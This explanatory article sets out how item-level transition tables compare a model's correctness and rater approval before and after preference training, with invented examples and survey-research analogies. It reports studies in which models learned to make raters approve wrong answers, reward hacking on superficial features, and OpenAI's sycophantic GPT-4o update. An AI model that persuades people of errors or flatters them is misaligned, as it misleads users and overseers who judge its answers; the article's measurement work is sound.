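# Item-level transition tables for answers before and after preference training

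## Preference training, rater verdicts and answer keys

An item-level transition table compares a language model before and after a round of training, question by question. For each question, or *item*, the table records whether each version answered correctly and whether a human rater approved its answer. Each version answers each item once. The table is useful for studying preference training, the stage in which developers adjust a model so that people rate its answers more highly. The version before preference training is the *earlier model*, and the version after it is the *later model*.

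The table exists because people can approve more of a model's answers without more of those answers being right.

### How preference training works

The usual starting point is a model that can already follow instructions. Preference training then adds three steps.

First, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person says which is better. Second, the developer trains a *reward model*, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number intended to predict the human choice. Third, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

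Preference training began with agents acting in an environment. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the method, in which people compare short segments of the agents' behaviour. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. Most later work copies InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired 40 contractors, collected their rankings of outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 against the resulting reward model. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

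The second step usually relies on a simple formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives two answers the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

When one answer scores one point higher than another, the reward model predicts that people will choose it about 73% of the time. With a two-point lead, the prediction is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices. In the third step, developers normally subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is only reliable on answers similar to those it learned from.

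*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can do preference training without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In this method, called DPO, an answer's score depends on how much more probable the language model now makes it than the starting model did. Putting that score into the Bradley–Terry formula lets the developer train directly on the recorded comparisons. A transition table is built the same way whichever method is used, because both involve an earlier model and a later one.

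The choice of which two versions to compare does matter. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that preference training is now one of three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on text. Another is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, which directly trains for correctness. If that stage also falls between the two versions, the table mixes its effects with those of preference training.

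The recorded comparisons don't show whether the winning answer was correct. Lambert notes that the preferred answer is often just better than the alternatives shown, and that sometimes every answer shown is wrong. The formula also leaves out correctness. It uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to both answers doesn't change the prediction, and there is no score above which an answer becomes right. A preference rate such as InstructGPT's 85% cannot fill in a transition table, because it describes pairs of answers and the table needs a separate judgement on each one.

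### Correctness, verdict and reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), whose experiment supplies much of the evidence on this subject, distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse.

*Correctness* is whether an answer is right according to an answer key, regardless of what any rater thought of it. For a program, the key is a full suite of tests, all of which the program must pass. For a reading question, people have to make the key. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a set of multiple-choice questions on articles of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). To make its key, three or five annotators read each article with no time limit and answered every question on it. The researchers combined those answers with the question writer's own and took the majority. They discarded any question that had no majority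 answer or that most annotators found ambiguous, which left 6,737 of 7,620.

Even then the key is not perfect. When new annotators answered a sample of the questions without a time limit, their majority vote matched the key 93.5% of the time. A transition table counts an answer as right if it matches the key, and a few entries in any human-made key are probably wrong or at least arguable.

The *verdict* is one rater's judgement of one answer, reduced to approved or rejected. Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that an answer was correct, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and counted only confidence above 50% as approval. They therefore recorded unsure raters as rejecting the answer. Counting unsure raters as approving would have raised every approval figure or left it unchanged.

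The *training reward* is the number that the language model is trained to raise. It stands in for human verdicts because asking a person to judge every training answer would cost too much. Commercial developers often combine several signals in it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the factors in the company's rewards.

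That document mostly describes a case where the blend went wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The small group of users who tested it before release seemed to like it. But the update also flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signals had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding such behaviour in check. The parallel is loose because the problem was flattery rather than wrong answers, but favourable user reactions still accompanied a change that OpenAI itself judged to be for the worse.

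### Why raters approve wrong answers

The table would be of little use if raters always recognised a right answer, because their verdicts would then match correctness. The two are most likely to differ when raters have little time, or when they could not check the answer however long they had.

Pang and colleagues measured the effect of a time limit while building their dataset. A second group of annotators got 40 seconds to skim or search each article and five more to choose an answer. For half of the questions in the final dataset, most of these annotators chose a wrong answer. When new annotators answered a sample of these harder questions without a time limit, their majority vote matched the answer key on 89.1% of them.

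More time does not always help so much, though. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges picked answers under a time limit, some of them with written arguments to read alongside the passage. Raising the limit from 60 to 90 seconds improved accuracy only slightly. Longer limits helped most when judges had only the passage, and the researchers concluded that lack of reading time was probably not what held back the judges who also had arguments. Those limits were all short, so the result is little guide to the effect of allowing an hour. It does suggest that persuasive arguments cause difficulties apart from time pressure, and the model answers that raters read usually contain such arguments.

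Lack of knowledge is harder to fix by giving raters more time. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a model's explanation of its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Many of the questions were on specialist subjects that most participants did not know. People overestimated how often the models were right when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate.

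Tone has a similar effect. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed models to write either cautiously or assertively, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks of a subset. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. The paper also found that when raters gave each answer a single overall score, a factual error lowered that score much less than a refusal to answer did, probably because raters can spot a refusal at a glance but have to look up a claim to find out that it is false.

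Asking raters how sure they are does not reliably identify their wrong verdicts. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims with the help of retrieved evidence or a model's explanation. When they were wrong, their average confidence was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A reward model trained on hurried or underinformed judgements will tend to give high scores to whatever impressed those judges. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), higher reward usually goes with better answers early in training, but superficial features can come to dominate the score later, once the model is producing answers unlike those the reward was built on. If the people who later test the model share the weaknesses of the people who supplied the training data, their approval may rise along with the reward while correctness stays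 the same.

### Approval rate, accuracy and false positive rate

The *approval rate* is the share of all a model's answers that raters approve. *Accuracy* is the share of all its answers that are right according to the answer key. The *false positive rate* is the share of its wrong answers that raters approve.

Suppose two models each answer the same 100 questions, with these (invented) results:

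| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, approved | 35 | 38 |
| Right, rejected | 15 | 13 |
| Wrong, approved | 20 | 32 |
| Wrong, rejected | 30 | 17 |

The earlier model's accuracy is 50% (35 + 15), and its approval rate is 55% (35 + 20). Raters approved 20 of its 50 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 40%. The later model's accuracy is 51%, and its approval rate is 70%. Raters approved 32 of its 49 wrong answers, a false positive rate of about 65%.

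The three rates fit together in one line:

$$\text{approval} = \text{accuracy} \times t + (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times f$$

Here $f$ is the false positive rate and $t$ is the share of right answers that raters approve. Approval can go up because the model is right more often, because raters approve more of its right answers, or because they approve more of its wrong ones. Only the first is an improvement in correctness. The second might still be useful, since people are unlikely to benefit from a right answer they don't believe.

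False positive rates are hard to compare across two models because the earlier model's 50 wrong answers and the later model's 49 may not be to the same questions, and errors are easier to spot on some questions than on others. Wen and colleagues therefore calculated the rate only on "both-wrong" items, which both of their models answered wrongly. This makes the comparison fairer, but the rate then covers only a subset of each model's errors and will generally differ from the rate for all of them.

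### A blinded comparison before and after training

A change in verdicts can be attributed to the training only if the rest of the procedure stays the same. Both models answer the same questions, and raters have the same time limit and source material for both models' answers. Raters are not told which model wrote an answer, because those who expect the newer model to be better may judge it more leniently.

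No rater sees the same question twice, either. Someone who has already spent several minutes on a question knows more about it, and would judge the second answer more accurately for reasons unrelated to the model. But because the two answers to an item go to different people, a rejection followed by an approval may reflect a stricter rater followed by a more lenient one.

Wen and colleagues ran their comparison this way, sampling 250 reading questions from QuALITY and 250 programming problems from the APPS benchmark. Their earlier model had already learned to imitate example answers, so it was attempting the task properly before preference training. Raters had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they could write and run their own tests on the programs. The interface blocked copying so that raters couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT.

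The researchers also tried to ensure that the raters were competent and wanted to be right. They trained 45 people for the reading task and kept 35, dropping those with very low accuracy and especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20. Raters earned $3 for each correct judgement on a reading question and $1.50 for each incorrect one. Approval here therefore means that a motivated person believed the answer was correct, a stricter standard than a casual user's thumbs-up.

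Even blinded raters may begin to guess which model wrote which answer once they have seen enough of them, because preference training often changes a model's style. The study also assigned questions to raters at random, which prevents anyone from deliberately giving either model the more lenient raters but does not prevent such guesses.

A comparison like this one usually gives two percentages for each model. In the invented example, approval rose by 15 points and accuracy by 1, but these figures don't show how individual answers changed.

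## The sixteen cells and what each one means

The four rows of the invented example above are the four *states* an answer can be in: *right-approved*, *right-rejected*, *wrong-approved* and *wrong-rejected*. A right answer matches the answer key, and a wrong one doesn't. "Approved" means that the rater believed the answer, and "rejected" means that the rater did not, though the rater may only have been unsure.

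Each item has one answer from before preference training and one from after it. Each answer puts the item in one of four states, possibly the same one both times, so the transition table has sixteen cells, one for each combination of earlier and later state.

### Building the table from one row per item

The raw data need one row per item, with four yes/no entries in each row. Four invented items might look like this:

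| Item | Earlier answer right? | Earlier answer approved? | Later answer right? | Later answer approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |

The first two entries give the item's state under the earlier model, which determines its row in the transition table. The last two give its state under the later model, which determines its column. Each item adds one to the cell where its row and column meet. Item 2 went from wrong-rejected to wrong-approved, and item 3 went from wrong-approved to right-approved.

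Each item's two answers have to stay linked. If a file lists the two models' results in different orders without item numbers, researchers can still calculate both accuracies and both approval rates, but they can't build the transition table. An item that lacks one of its four entries, perhaps because a rater skipped an answer, can't be placed in a cell. Dropping a few such items does little harm unless raters tend to skip a particular kind of answer, such as very long ones. Refusals and partly correct answers need a coding rule that the researchers set before they see any results.

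Example A is an invented comparison of two models on 200 items. The rows show each item's state under the earlier model, and the columns show its state under the later one.

| Earlier model ↓ Later model → | Right-approved | Right-rejected | Wrong-approved | Wrong-rejected | Earlier total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-approved | 70 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 80 |
| Right-rejected | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong-approved | 4 | 1 | 30 | 5 | 40 |
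| Wrong-rejected | 4 | 2 | 29 | 25 | 60 |
| Later total | 86 | 16 | 64 | 34 | 200 |

The row totals describe the earlier model, which answered 80 + 20 = 100 items correctly and had 80 + 40 = 120 answers approved by raters. The column totals describe the later model, which answered 86 + 16 = 102 items correctly and had 86 + 64 = 150 answers approved. Accuracy rose from 50% to 51% and approval from 60% to 75%. The sixteen cells determine these totals, but many other sets of cell values would give the same totals, including those in Example B in the next section.

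### Lazarsfeld's turnover tables

The form of the table comes from research on voters. In the 1940s Paul Lazarsfeld, a sociologist at Columbia University, used a *panel*, a group of people interviewed repeatedly, to study how people make up their minds during election campaigns. Levenson's encyclopedia article *Panel Studies* traces the technique to earlier work by Stuart Rice, who followed students at Dartmouth College through the 1924 presidential campaign. According to Jeřábek's *Paul Lazarsfeld’s Methodological Innovations and Their Importance Today* (2022), Lazarsfeld's contribution was a method for analysing how the same people's responses change between two interviews.

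The method starts from the *turnover table*, which cross-tabulates a variable with itself at a later date. The preface to *The People's Choice*, a study of the 1940 election in Erie County, Ohio, gives an example (Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, 2025, in the Greek edition, *H επιλογή του πολίτη*). It compares what 483 people intended to do in October with what they did in November. The Democrats had 42% of the people who named a party in October and 41% of those who voted, but 65 of the 483 people, or 13%, had not done what they said they would.

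Individual cells of that table were also informative. Six people who had told interviewers they would not vote did vote, all for the Republican candidate. When interviewers asked why, all six said that a Republican campaign worker had visited at the last moment and persuaded them. Each cell of a transition table likewise gives researchers a list of particular answers to go back and read.

A turnover table that tracks one yes/no variable across two interviews has four cells. With two yes/no variables, each person falls into one of four combinations at each interview, so the table has sixteen cells. Lazarsfeld called this a *sixteenfold table*. The transition table is a sixteenfold table with correctness and the verdict as its variables.

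Lazarsfeld wanted it to answer a causal question. James Coleman, who trained under him, described the question in a passage Jeřábek quotes as whether either of two attitudes affects the other, and how to measure the effect. In 1940 most people who intended to vote Republican liked Wendell Willkie, the party's candidate, and most who intended to vote Democratic did not. A single interview could not show whether liking Willkie led people to vote Republican or being a Republican voter led them to like Willkie.

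*投票行動論序説(2)* (間場, 1980), a Japanese review of voting research, reproduces the sixteenfold table that Lazarsfeld used, which covers 266 people interviewed twice. The informative cases were the 24 people whose two attitudes clashed at the first interview, such as those who planned to vote Republican but disliked Willkie, and agreed at the second because one of the two had changed. Of these, 22 had changed their view of Willkie and two had changed their vote intention. Across the whole table, there were 30 changes of view about Willkie and seven changes of vote intention. The researchers judged vote intention to be the stronger influence.

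A transition table of model answers has the same cells but doesn't call for that inference, because a rater's verdict doesn't change whether an answer is correct. People's preferences do shape what the later model writes, but those judgements are collected for training, usually on other prompts, and are not in the table.

Levenson's example of 671 imaginary married couples voting on whether to add fluoride to the water supply is a little closer. The two variables are the husband's opinion and the wife's, much as correctness belongs to the answer and the verdict to the rater. In 65 couples, the spouses moved from disagreement to agreement because one of them changed sides. The wife changed in 50 of these, so Levenson infers that the husbands had more influence. In Example A, 19 items went from a clash between verdict and correctness under the earlier model to a match under the later one because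 only one of the two changed. The verdict changed in 13 and correctness in six. These counts don't show that correctness was the stronger influence, as Levenson's reasoning would imply, because spouses can persuade each other but a rater cannot make an answer correct. No one changed their mind, either, since the later answer is a new text from an altered model and a different rater judged it.

So the sixteen cells have a more modest use here, which is to count what happened to each item.

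### What each group of cells records

The cells of Example A fall into these groups:

| What happened | Change of state | Items |
|---|---|---|
| State stayed the same | the diagonal, from top left to bottom right | 70 + 8 + 30 + 25 = 133 |
| Repair | either wrong state → either right state | 4 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 11 |
| Breakage | either right state → either wrong state | 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9 |
| Right answer gained approval | right-rejected → right-approved | 8 |
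| Right answer lost approval | right-approved → right-rejected | 5 |
| Newly approved error | wrong-rejected → wrong-approved | 29 |
| Newly rejected error | wrong-approved → wrong-rejected | 5 |

A *repair* is an item that the earlier model got wrong and the later model got right. A repair counts as noticed if raters rejected the wrong answer and approved the right one, although no rater saw both answers. Raters noticed four of the eleven repairs. Of the seven they missed, they approved both answers on four and rejected both on two. On the last one, they approved the wrong answer and rejected the right one, which lowered the approval rate even though the answer had improved.

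A *breakage* is an item that the earlier model got right and the later model got wrong. Raters noticed two of the nine breakages, approving the right answer and rejecting the wrong one. They missed the other seven, which vary in severity. On three, they approved both answers, so a user who relied on the answers they approved would have been right before training and wrong after it. On two, they rejected both answers, so the same user would have relied on neither. On the last two, they rejected the right answer and approved the wrong one, which raises the approval rate.

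Eight right answers gained approval and five lost it. Neither group affects accuracy, since both answers to each of these items were correct.

The largest group of changes is the 29 *newly approved errors*. Both models got these items wrong, but raters rejected the earlier model's answer and approved the later model's. The later answer may be the same mistake with a better argument or a different mistake that is harder to spot, or the second rater may have been more lenient. Telling these cases apart requires reading the answers. On five other items, raters approved the earlier model's wrong answer and rejected the later model's wrong answer.

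The 133 items on the diagonal kept their state, but their answers may have changed. For example, if the later model replaces one wrong answer with another and raters reject both, the item is still among the 25 in the bottom right corner. The 30 items that were wrong-approved under both models don't count toward any measure of change, but they make up nearly half of the later model's 64 approved errors.

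### Net change as a sum of cells

Only repairs and breakages affect the number of right answers:

$$\Delta_{\text{right}} = \text{repairs} - \text{breakages} = 11 - 9 = 2$$

The change in approvals takes eight cells. Write $n(\text{WR} \to \text{RA})$ for the number of items that went from wrong-rejected to right-approved, and so on, with R or W for right or wrong and then A or R for approved or rejected. The items that gained approval are

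$$G = n(\text{RR} \to \text{RA}) + n(\text{RR} \to \text{WA}) + n(\text{WR} \to \text{RA}) + n(\text{WR} \to \text{WA})$$

and the items that lost it are

$$L = n(\text{RA} \to \text{RR}) + n(\text{RA} \to \text{WR}) + n(\text{WA} \to \text{RR}) + n(\text{WA} \to \text{WR})$$

In Example A, $G$ is 8 + 2 + 4 + 29 = 43 and $L$ is 5 + 2 + 1 + 5 = 13, so

$$\Delta_{\text{approved}} = G - L = 43 - 13 = 30$$

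Sorting the same eight cells by what happened to correctness shows where the 30 extra approvals came from:

| Items | Gained approval | Lost approval | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under both models | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| Repairs | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Breakages | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong under both models | 29 | 5 | +24 |
| All | 43 | 13 | +30 |

Four-fifths of the net rise in approvals came from questions that both models got wrong. The eleven repairs added only three approvals. This breakdown holds whatever caused the changes, but it doesn't show that preference training caused them, because some verdicts would differ even if the same model answered twice. Later sections apply paired tests to these counts.

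Wrong-approved answers rose by 24, from 40 to 64, which matches the contribution of the both-wrong items only by coincidence. Five items entered the wrong-approved column through breakages and five left the wrong-approved row through repairs, so the two flows cancelled. With eight breakages into that column instead of five, the total would have risen by 27, while the both-wrong items would still have contributed 24.

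The table also records changes in items whose approval stays the same. Suppose the earlier model writes a program that works on the few inputs the rater tries but fails the full test suite, and the rater approves it. The later model's program passes every test, and another rater approves that one. The transition table counts this item in the third row and first column, from wrong-approved to right-approved, along with three others in Example A. Because raters approved both programs, the item adds one to accuracy without changing approval.

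Two separate turnover tables, one for correctness and one for the verdict, would lose this item's history. The item would appear in the first as one of eleven repairs and in the second as one of the 107 items that raters approved both times. Only four of the eleven answers that became right were among the 43 that gained approval, but a reader with just these two tables might easily assume that most of them were.

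### Shares of all items and shares of a row

Dividing a cell count by the total number of items gives the cell's share of all items, and the sixteen shares add up to 100%. Dividing it by its row total instead gives the share of answers from that row's starting state that finished in the cell's end state, so each row adds up to 100%.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Levenson reproduces a turnover table of 760 people's voting intentions in August and October of the 1948 presidential campaign in Elmira, New York. Between the two interviews, 54 Republicans became undecided and 22 undecided people became Republicans. Those are about 7% and 3% of the panel, so the larger flow was away from the party. But the August rows held 440 Republicans and only 136 undecided people. As shares of their rows, the figures are 12% and 16%, so an undecided person was more likely to become a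 Republican than a Republican was to become undecided.

Levenson describes row percentages as estimates of "transition probabilities" and recommends them for comparing people who started in the same position. Singer and Spilerman (1976), in *Some Methodological Issues in the Analysis of Longitudinal Surveys*, define the entries of an observed transition matrix the same way, as the number of people who moved from one state to another divided by the number who started in the first state.

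In Example A, the 29 newly approved errors make up 14.5% of all items, and the eight right answers that gained approval make up 4%. Shares of all items are the relevant figures for explaining the rise in approval, and by that measure newly approved errors contributed more than three times as much as newly approved right answers. The two are fairly close as shares of their rows. Approved wrong answers replaced 48% of the 60 wrong-rejected answers, and approved right answers replaced 40% of the 20 right-rejected answers.

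The row shares therefore suggest that the later model's answers were more convincing in general, or its raters more lenient. They give less support to the idea that the model had become good at defending errors in particular. Errors make up most of the gain partly because the earlier model had three times as many rejected wrong answers as rejected right ones. This interpretation is tentative at best, because the right-rejected row has only 20 items, but the overall shares would not have suggested it.

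Dividing each cell by its column total shows how the later model's answers in each category are distributed across the earlier model's categories. Of the later model's 64 wrong-approved answers, 45% were to items where raters had rejected the earlier model's wrong answer, 47% were to items where they had approved its wrong answer, and 8% were to items it had answered correctly. These percentages are useful for tracing the origin of errors that people would now accept.

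Row shares are less dependable as forecasts, despite the name "transition probabilities". A second, identical round of training might not move items at the same rates. If it did, about 24% of the items that began as wrong-rejected in Example A would be wrong-rejected after the second round, a figure calculated by multiplying the matrix of row shares by itself.

Singer and Spilerman describe how Blumen, Kogan and McCarthy tried this in 1955 on records of the industries people worked in. They used rates of movement over three months to predict where workers would be after four, eight and eleven quarters. Each time, more workers were in their original industry than predicted, and the gap grew with the length of the forecast. They proposed that the workers were a mixture of people who moved and people who never did. A model that allowed for both kinds fitted the records better.

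Test questions are probably a mixture too. Some will be too hard for either round of training to produce a right answer or even a convincing wrong one, so the real figure would probably be higher than 24%.

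## Why before-and-after totals cannot show which answers changed

An evaluation that reports one accuracy and one approval rate for each model gives only the totals of a transition table. The difference between two totals is the *net change*. The *gross change* is the number of items that changed in either direction. Example A had 11 repairs and 9 breakages, so right answers had a net change of 2 and a gross change of 20.

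Employment figures show how far apart the two can be. In February 1963 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveyed men aged 16 to 21 who were no longer in school, and it surveyed them again two years later. *Panel Studies* reproduces the results for those who were in the labour force both times, in thousands:

| 1963 ↓ 1965 → | Employed | Unemployed | 1963 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 1,628 | 101 | 1,729 |
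| Unemployed | 298 | 99 | 397 |
| 1965 total | 1,926 | 200 | 2,126 |

The employment rate rose from 81.3% to 90.6%, a net gain of 197,000 men, or about 9% of the group. But 298,000 men found work and 101,000 lost it, so 399,000 men, or 19% of the group, changed status. The number who change status always exceeds the net change by twice the smaller of the two flows, and you can't calculate that flow from the totals.

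The article compares the real table with two invented ones that have the same totals. In the first, nobody loses a job and 197,000 men find one, so net and gross change are equal. In the second, all 397,000 unemployed men find work while 200,000 employed men lose it, so gross change is about three times net change.

The real data contain a similar contrast. Employment rose by about nine percentage points among both high school graduates and dropouts, yet only 12% of the graduates changed employment status, compared with 26% of the dropouts. Of the men who had jobs in 1963, 1.6% of the graduates and 11.2% of the dropouts were out of work in 1965. The two trends alone would not show how much less secure the dropouts' jobs were.

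### A second table with the same totals

Example B is another invented comparison of two models on 200 items. Its totals are identical to those of Example A.

| Earlier model ↓ Later model → | Right-approved | Right-rejected | Wrong-approved | Wrong-rejected | Earlier total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-approved | 50 | 5 | 23 | 2 | 80 |
| Right-rejected | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong-approved | 4 | 1 | 30 | 5 | 40 |
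| Wrong-rejected | 24 | 2 | 9 | 25 | 60 |
| Later total | 86 | 16 | 64 | 34 | 200 |

Only four cells differ from Example A, and they form the corners of a rectangle. The top left and bottom right corners (70 and 29 in Example A) each lose 20 items, and the other two (3 and 4 in Example A) each gain 20. Every row and column that loses 20 items also gains 20, so no total changes. Moving nine more items from each of the first two corners in the same way would leave no newly approved errors and keep the totals the same.

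| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 11 | 31 |
| Breakages | 9 | 29 |
| Newly approved errors | 29 | 9 |
| Items that gained approval | 43 | 43 |
| Items that lost approval | 13 | 13 |

The last two rows match because all 20 items in each exchange keep the same pair of verdicts. Even a researcher who tracked the verdict on every item could not tell the two examples apart if they knew only the percentage of correct answers.

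The two examples would call for quite different responses from a developer. In Example A, 24 of the 30 extra approvals came from items that both models got wrong, and only three came from repairs. In Example B, 23 came from repairs and four from both-wrong items, so most of the extra approval went to answers that had become right. But Example B also includes 23 items on which raters approved a right answer from the earlier model and a wrong one from the later model. In Example A, a developer would want to know why raters now accept errors on items where they used to reject them. In Example B, the developer would first need to explain why the later model got 29 items wrong that the earlier model got right.

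Wen and colleagues found that preference training made raters approve substantially more answers while correctness barely improved. Both examples are consistent with that finding. The amount of gross change in real models has to be measured, which a later section discusses.

### The changing denominator of the false positive rate

The false positive rate, which measures how often raters believe a model's errors, cannot show which answers changed either. In both examples it rises from 40% (40 of the earlier model's 100 wrong answers) to 65% (64 of the later model's 98). The two rates cover different sets of items, because repairs leave the set of wrong answers and breakages enter it.

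The false positive rate can rise even when no error has become more convincing. Suppose training corrected 30 of the 60 wrong answers that raters had rejected and changed nothing else. Accuracy would rise from 50% to 65%, and raters would still approve the same 40 wrong answers. But the total number of wrong answers would fall from 100 to 70, so the false positive rate would rise from 40% to 57%.

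Separating the items that stayed wrong from those that entered or left shows what happened in the two examples:

| Wrong answers that raters approved | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Both-wrong items, earlier model | 35 of 89 (39%) | 35 of 69 (51%) |
| Both-wrong items, later model | 59 of 89 (66%) | 39 of 69 (57%) |
| Repairs, earlier model | 5 of 11 | 5 of 31 |
| Breakages, later model | 5 of 9 | 25 of 29 |

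In Example A, raters became much more likely to approve errors on the same questions. In Example B, the approval rate rose by only six points on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Most of the overall rise came from a change in which questions the model got wrong. It corrected answers that raters had mostly rejected, and gave wrong answers that raters mostly approved to questions it had previously answered correctly.

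Drug trials have the same problem when some patients die before doctors can measure the outcome. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, describes a hypothetical trial that measures quality of life after two years. In it, 20% of patients would survive with or without the drug, which raises their average quality of life from 700 to 900. Another 40% would survive only with the drug, with an average of 600, and 20% would survive only without it, with an average of 800. The rest would die either way. Treated survivors therefore average 700 and untreated survivors 750. The drug appears to lower quality of life by 50 points, although it raises it by 200 points for the only patients whose quality of life can be compared with and without the drug.

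Rubin's rule is that a causal comparison must use a common set of units. This is why Wen and colleagues restricted their false positive rate to items that both models got wrong, which correspond to patients who would survive with or without treatment. Nobody can observe whether a treated patient would have survived untreated, but Wen and colleagues could use an answer key to identify the items both models got wrong.

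The both-wrong rate leaves out breakages, though, which accounted for 25 of the later model's 64 approved errors in Example B. The overall figure of 65% is the relevant one for someone deciding how far to trust people's judgement of the later model's wrong answers. It is misleading only when used as evidence that the model has learned to defend errors it was already making.

### The limits that totals place on a cell

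Totals do rule some tables out. Take any cell, and call its row total $r$, its column total $c$ and the number of items $N$. The cell's items all belong to both the row and the column, so the cell can't be larger than the smaller total. For the lower limit, consider the $c$ items in the column. At most $N - r$ of them can come from other rows, because that is how many items the other rows hold. The remaining $c - (N - r)$ must be in the cell, unless that number is negative, in which case the cell may be empty. So the count $n$ satisfies

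$$\max(0,\; r + c - N) \;\le\; n \;\le\; \min(r, c)$$

For newly approved errors, $r$ is the earlier model's 60 wrong-rejected answers and $c$ is the later model's 64 wrong-approved answers. Since 60 + 64 − 200 is negative, the lower limit is 0, and the upper limit is 60. The same totals could therefore occur if there were no newly approved errors, or if raters approved a wrong answer from the later model on every item where they had rejected the earlier model's wrong answer.

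The same formula works for groups of cells if the totals are grouped to match:

| | Limits from the totals | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly approved errors | 0 to 60 | 29 | 9 |
| Repairs | 2 to 100 | 11 | 31 |
| Breakages | 0 to 98 | 9 | 29 |
| Items that gained approval | 30 to 80 | 43 | 43 |
| Items that lost approval | 0 to 50 | 13 | 13 |

Approvals rose by 30, so at least 30 items must have gained approval. The totals establish little else. If an item's later state were independent of its earlier one, we would expect 60 × 64 / 200, or about 19, newly approved errors. That estimate is ten too low for Example A and ten too high for Example B.

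Fréchet first described these limits, and Bonferroni and Hoeffding independently developed related results, according to *Bounds for Cell Entries in Contingency Tables Induced by Fixed Marginal Totals* (Dobra and Fienberg, 2001). Dobra and Fienberg were interested in the limits because statistical agencies publish totals while trying to keep the cells confidential, and if the limits are too narrow, a reader can work out facts about individuals. The limits are also *sharp*, meaning that some possible table reaches each end of the range, so the same totals cannot give a narrower range.

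More detailed totals could narrow the range of possible changes. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studies experiments in which each user of a website sees either an old version or a new one. If half the users shown each version click, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have turned every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker. Kallus narrows this range by grouping users by characteristics known in advance, calculating the limits for each group and adding them up.

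Test questions can be divided in the same way. Suppose that half of the 200 items are reading questions and half are programming problems, with these totals:

| | Reading | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-rejected, earlier model | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong-approved, later model | 25 | 39 |
| Right, earlier model | 55 | 45 |
| Right, later model | 50 | 52 |

Splitting the totals by task lowers the upper limit on newly approved errors from 60 to 45, with at most 25 among the reading questions and at most 20 among the programming problems. It also proves that there were at least five breakages, because the later model got five fewer reading questions right. The combined totals did not rule out the possibility that there were no breakages.

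Finer splits narrow the limits further, but they rarely give an exact answer. Kallus proves that the number of people harmed by a change can be determined exactly only if everyone in each group has the same outcome under at least one of the two versions. For breakages, this means that at least one of the models must be always right or always wrong within each group of questions. The limits are still worth calculating when a published evaluation reports only totals, and a later section applies them to real results.

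### When totals are enough

Totals are enough to show which model is more accurate or which one raters approve more often. They also include the number of approved errors, which is 64 for the later model in both examples. Someone who never used the earlier model and will ask questions like those in the test has no reason to prefer Example A's later model to Example B's.

The totals also don't have to come from the same questions. Graham Kalton's keynote in Statistics Canada's *Design and Analysis of Longitudinal Surveys* (1993) compares surveys that draw a new sample each time with panels that return to the same people. He judged new samples better for estimating levels, such as the poverty rate in a given year, because panels lose members over time and it is hard to add newcomers to the population. New samples can also measure net change, including the effect of people joining or leaving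 the population.

That argument carries over if users' questions change. A developer who wants to know how accurate a model is on this month's questions should sample those questions rather than rely on an old test set. Much of the argument doesn't carry over, however, because a test set doesn't lose questions the way a survey panel loses people who move or refuse a second interview. SSRIC, a social science teaching centre in the California State University system, also warns that asking people about a subject may itself change their opinions by the next interview. A model that starts each test afresh has no memory of the previous one, and assigning the two answers to different raters prevents rating the first from influencing how a rater judges the second.

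Pairing can also make the estimate of net change more precise, as Datta, O'Muircheartaigh and Scherpf (2020) note in *Longitudinal Surveys* about data from the same individuals. Kalton attributes this to the positive correlation between a person's answers at different times. With test questions, such a correlation probably comes from differences in difficulty. If each model answers a separate sample, one may get harder questions, and giving both models the same questions removes that difference.

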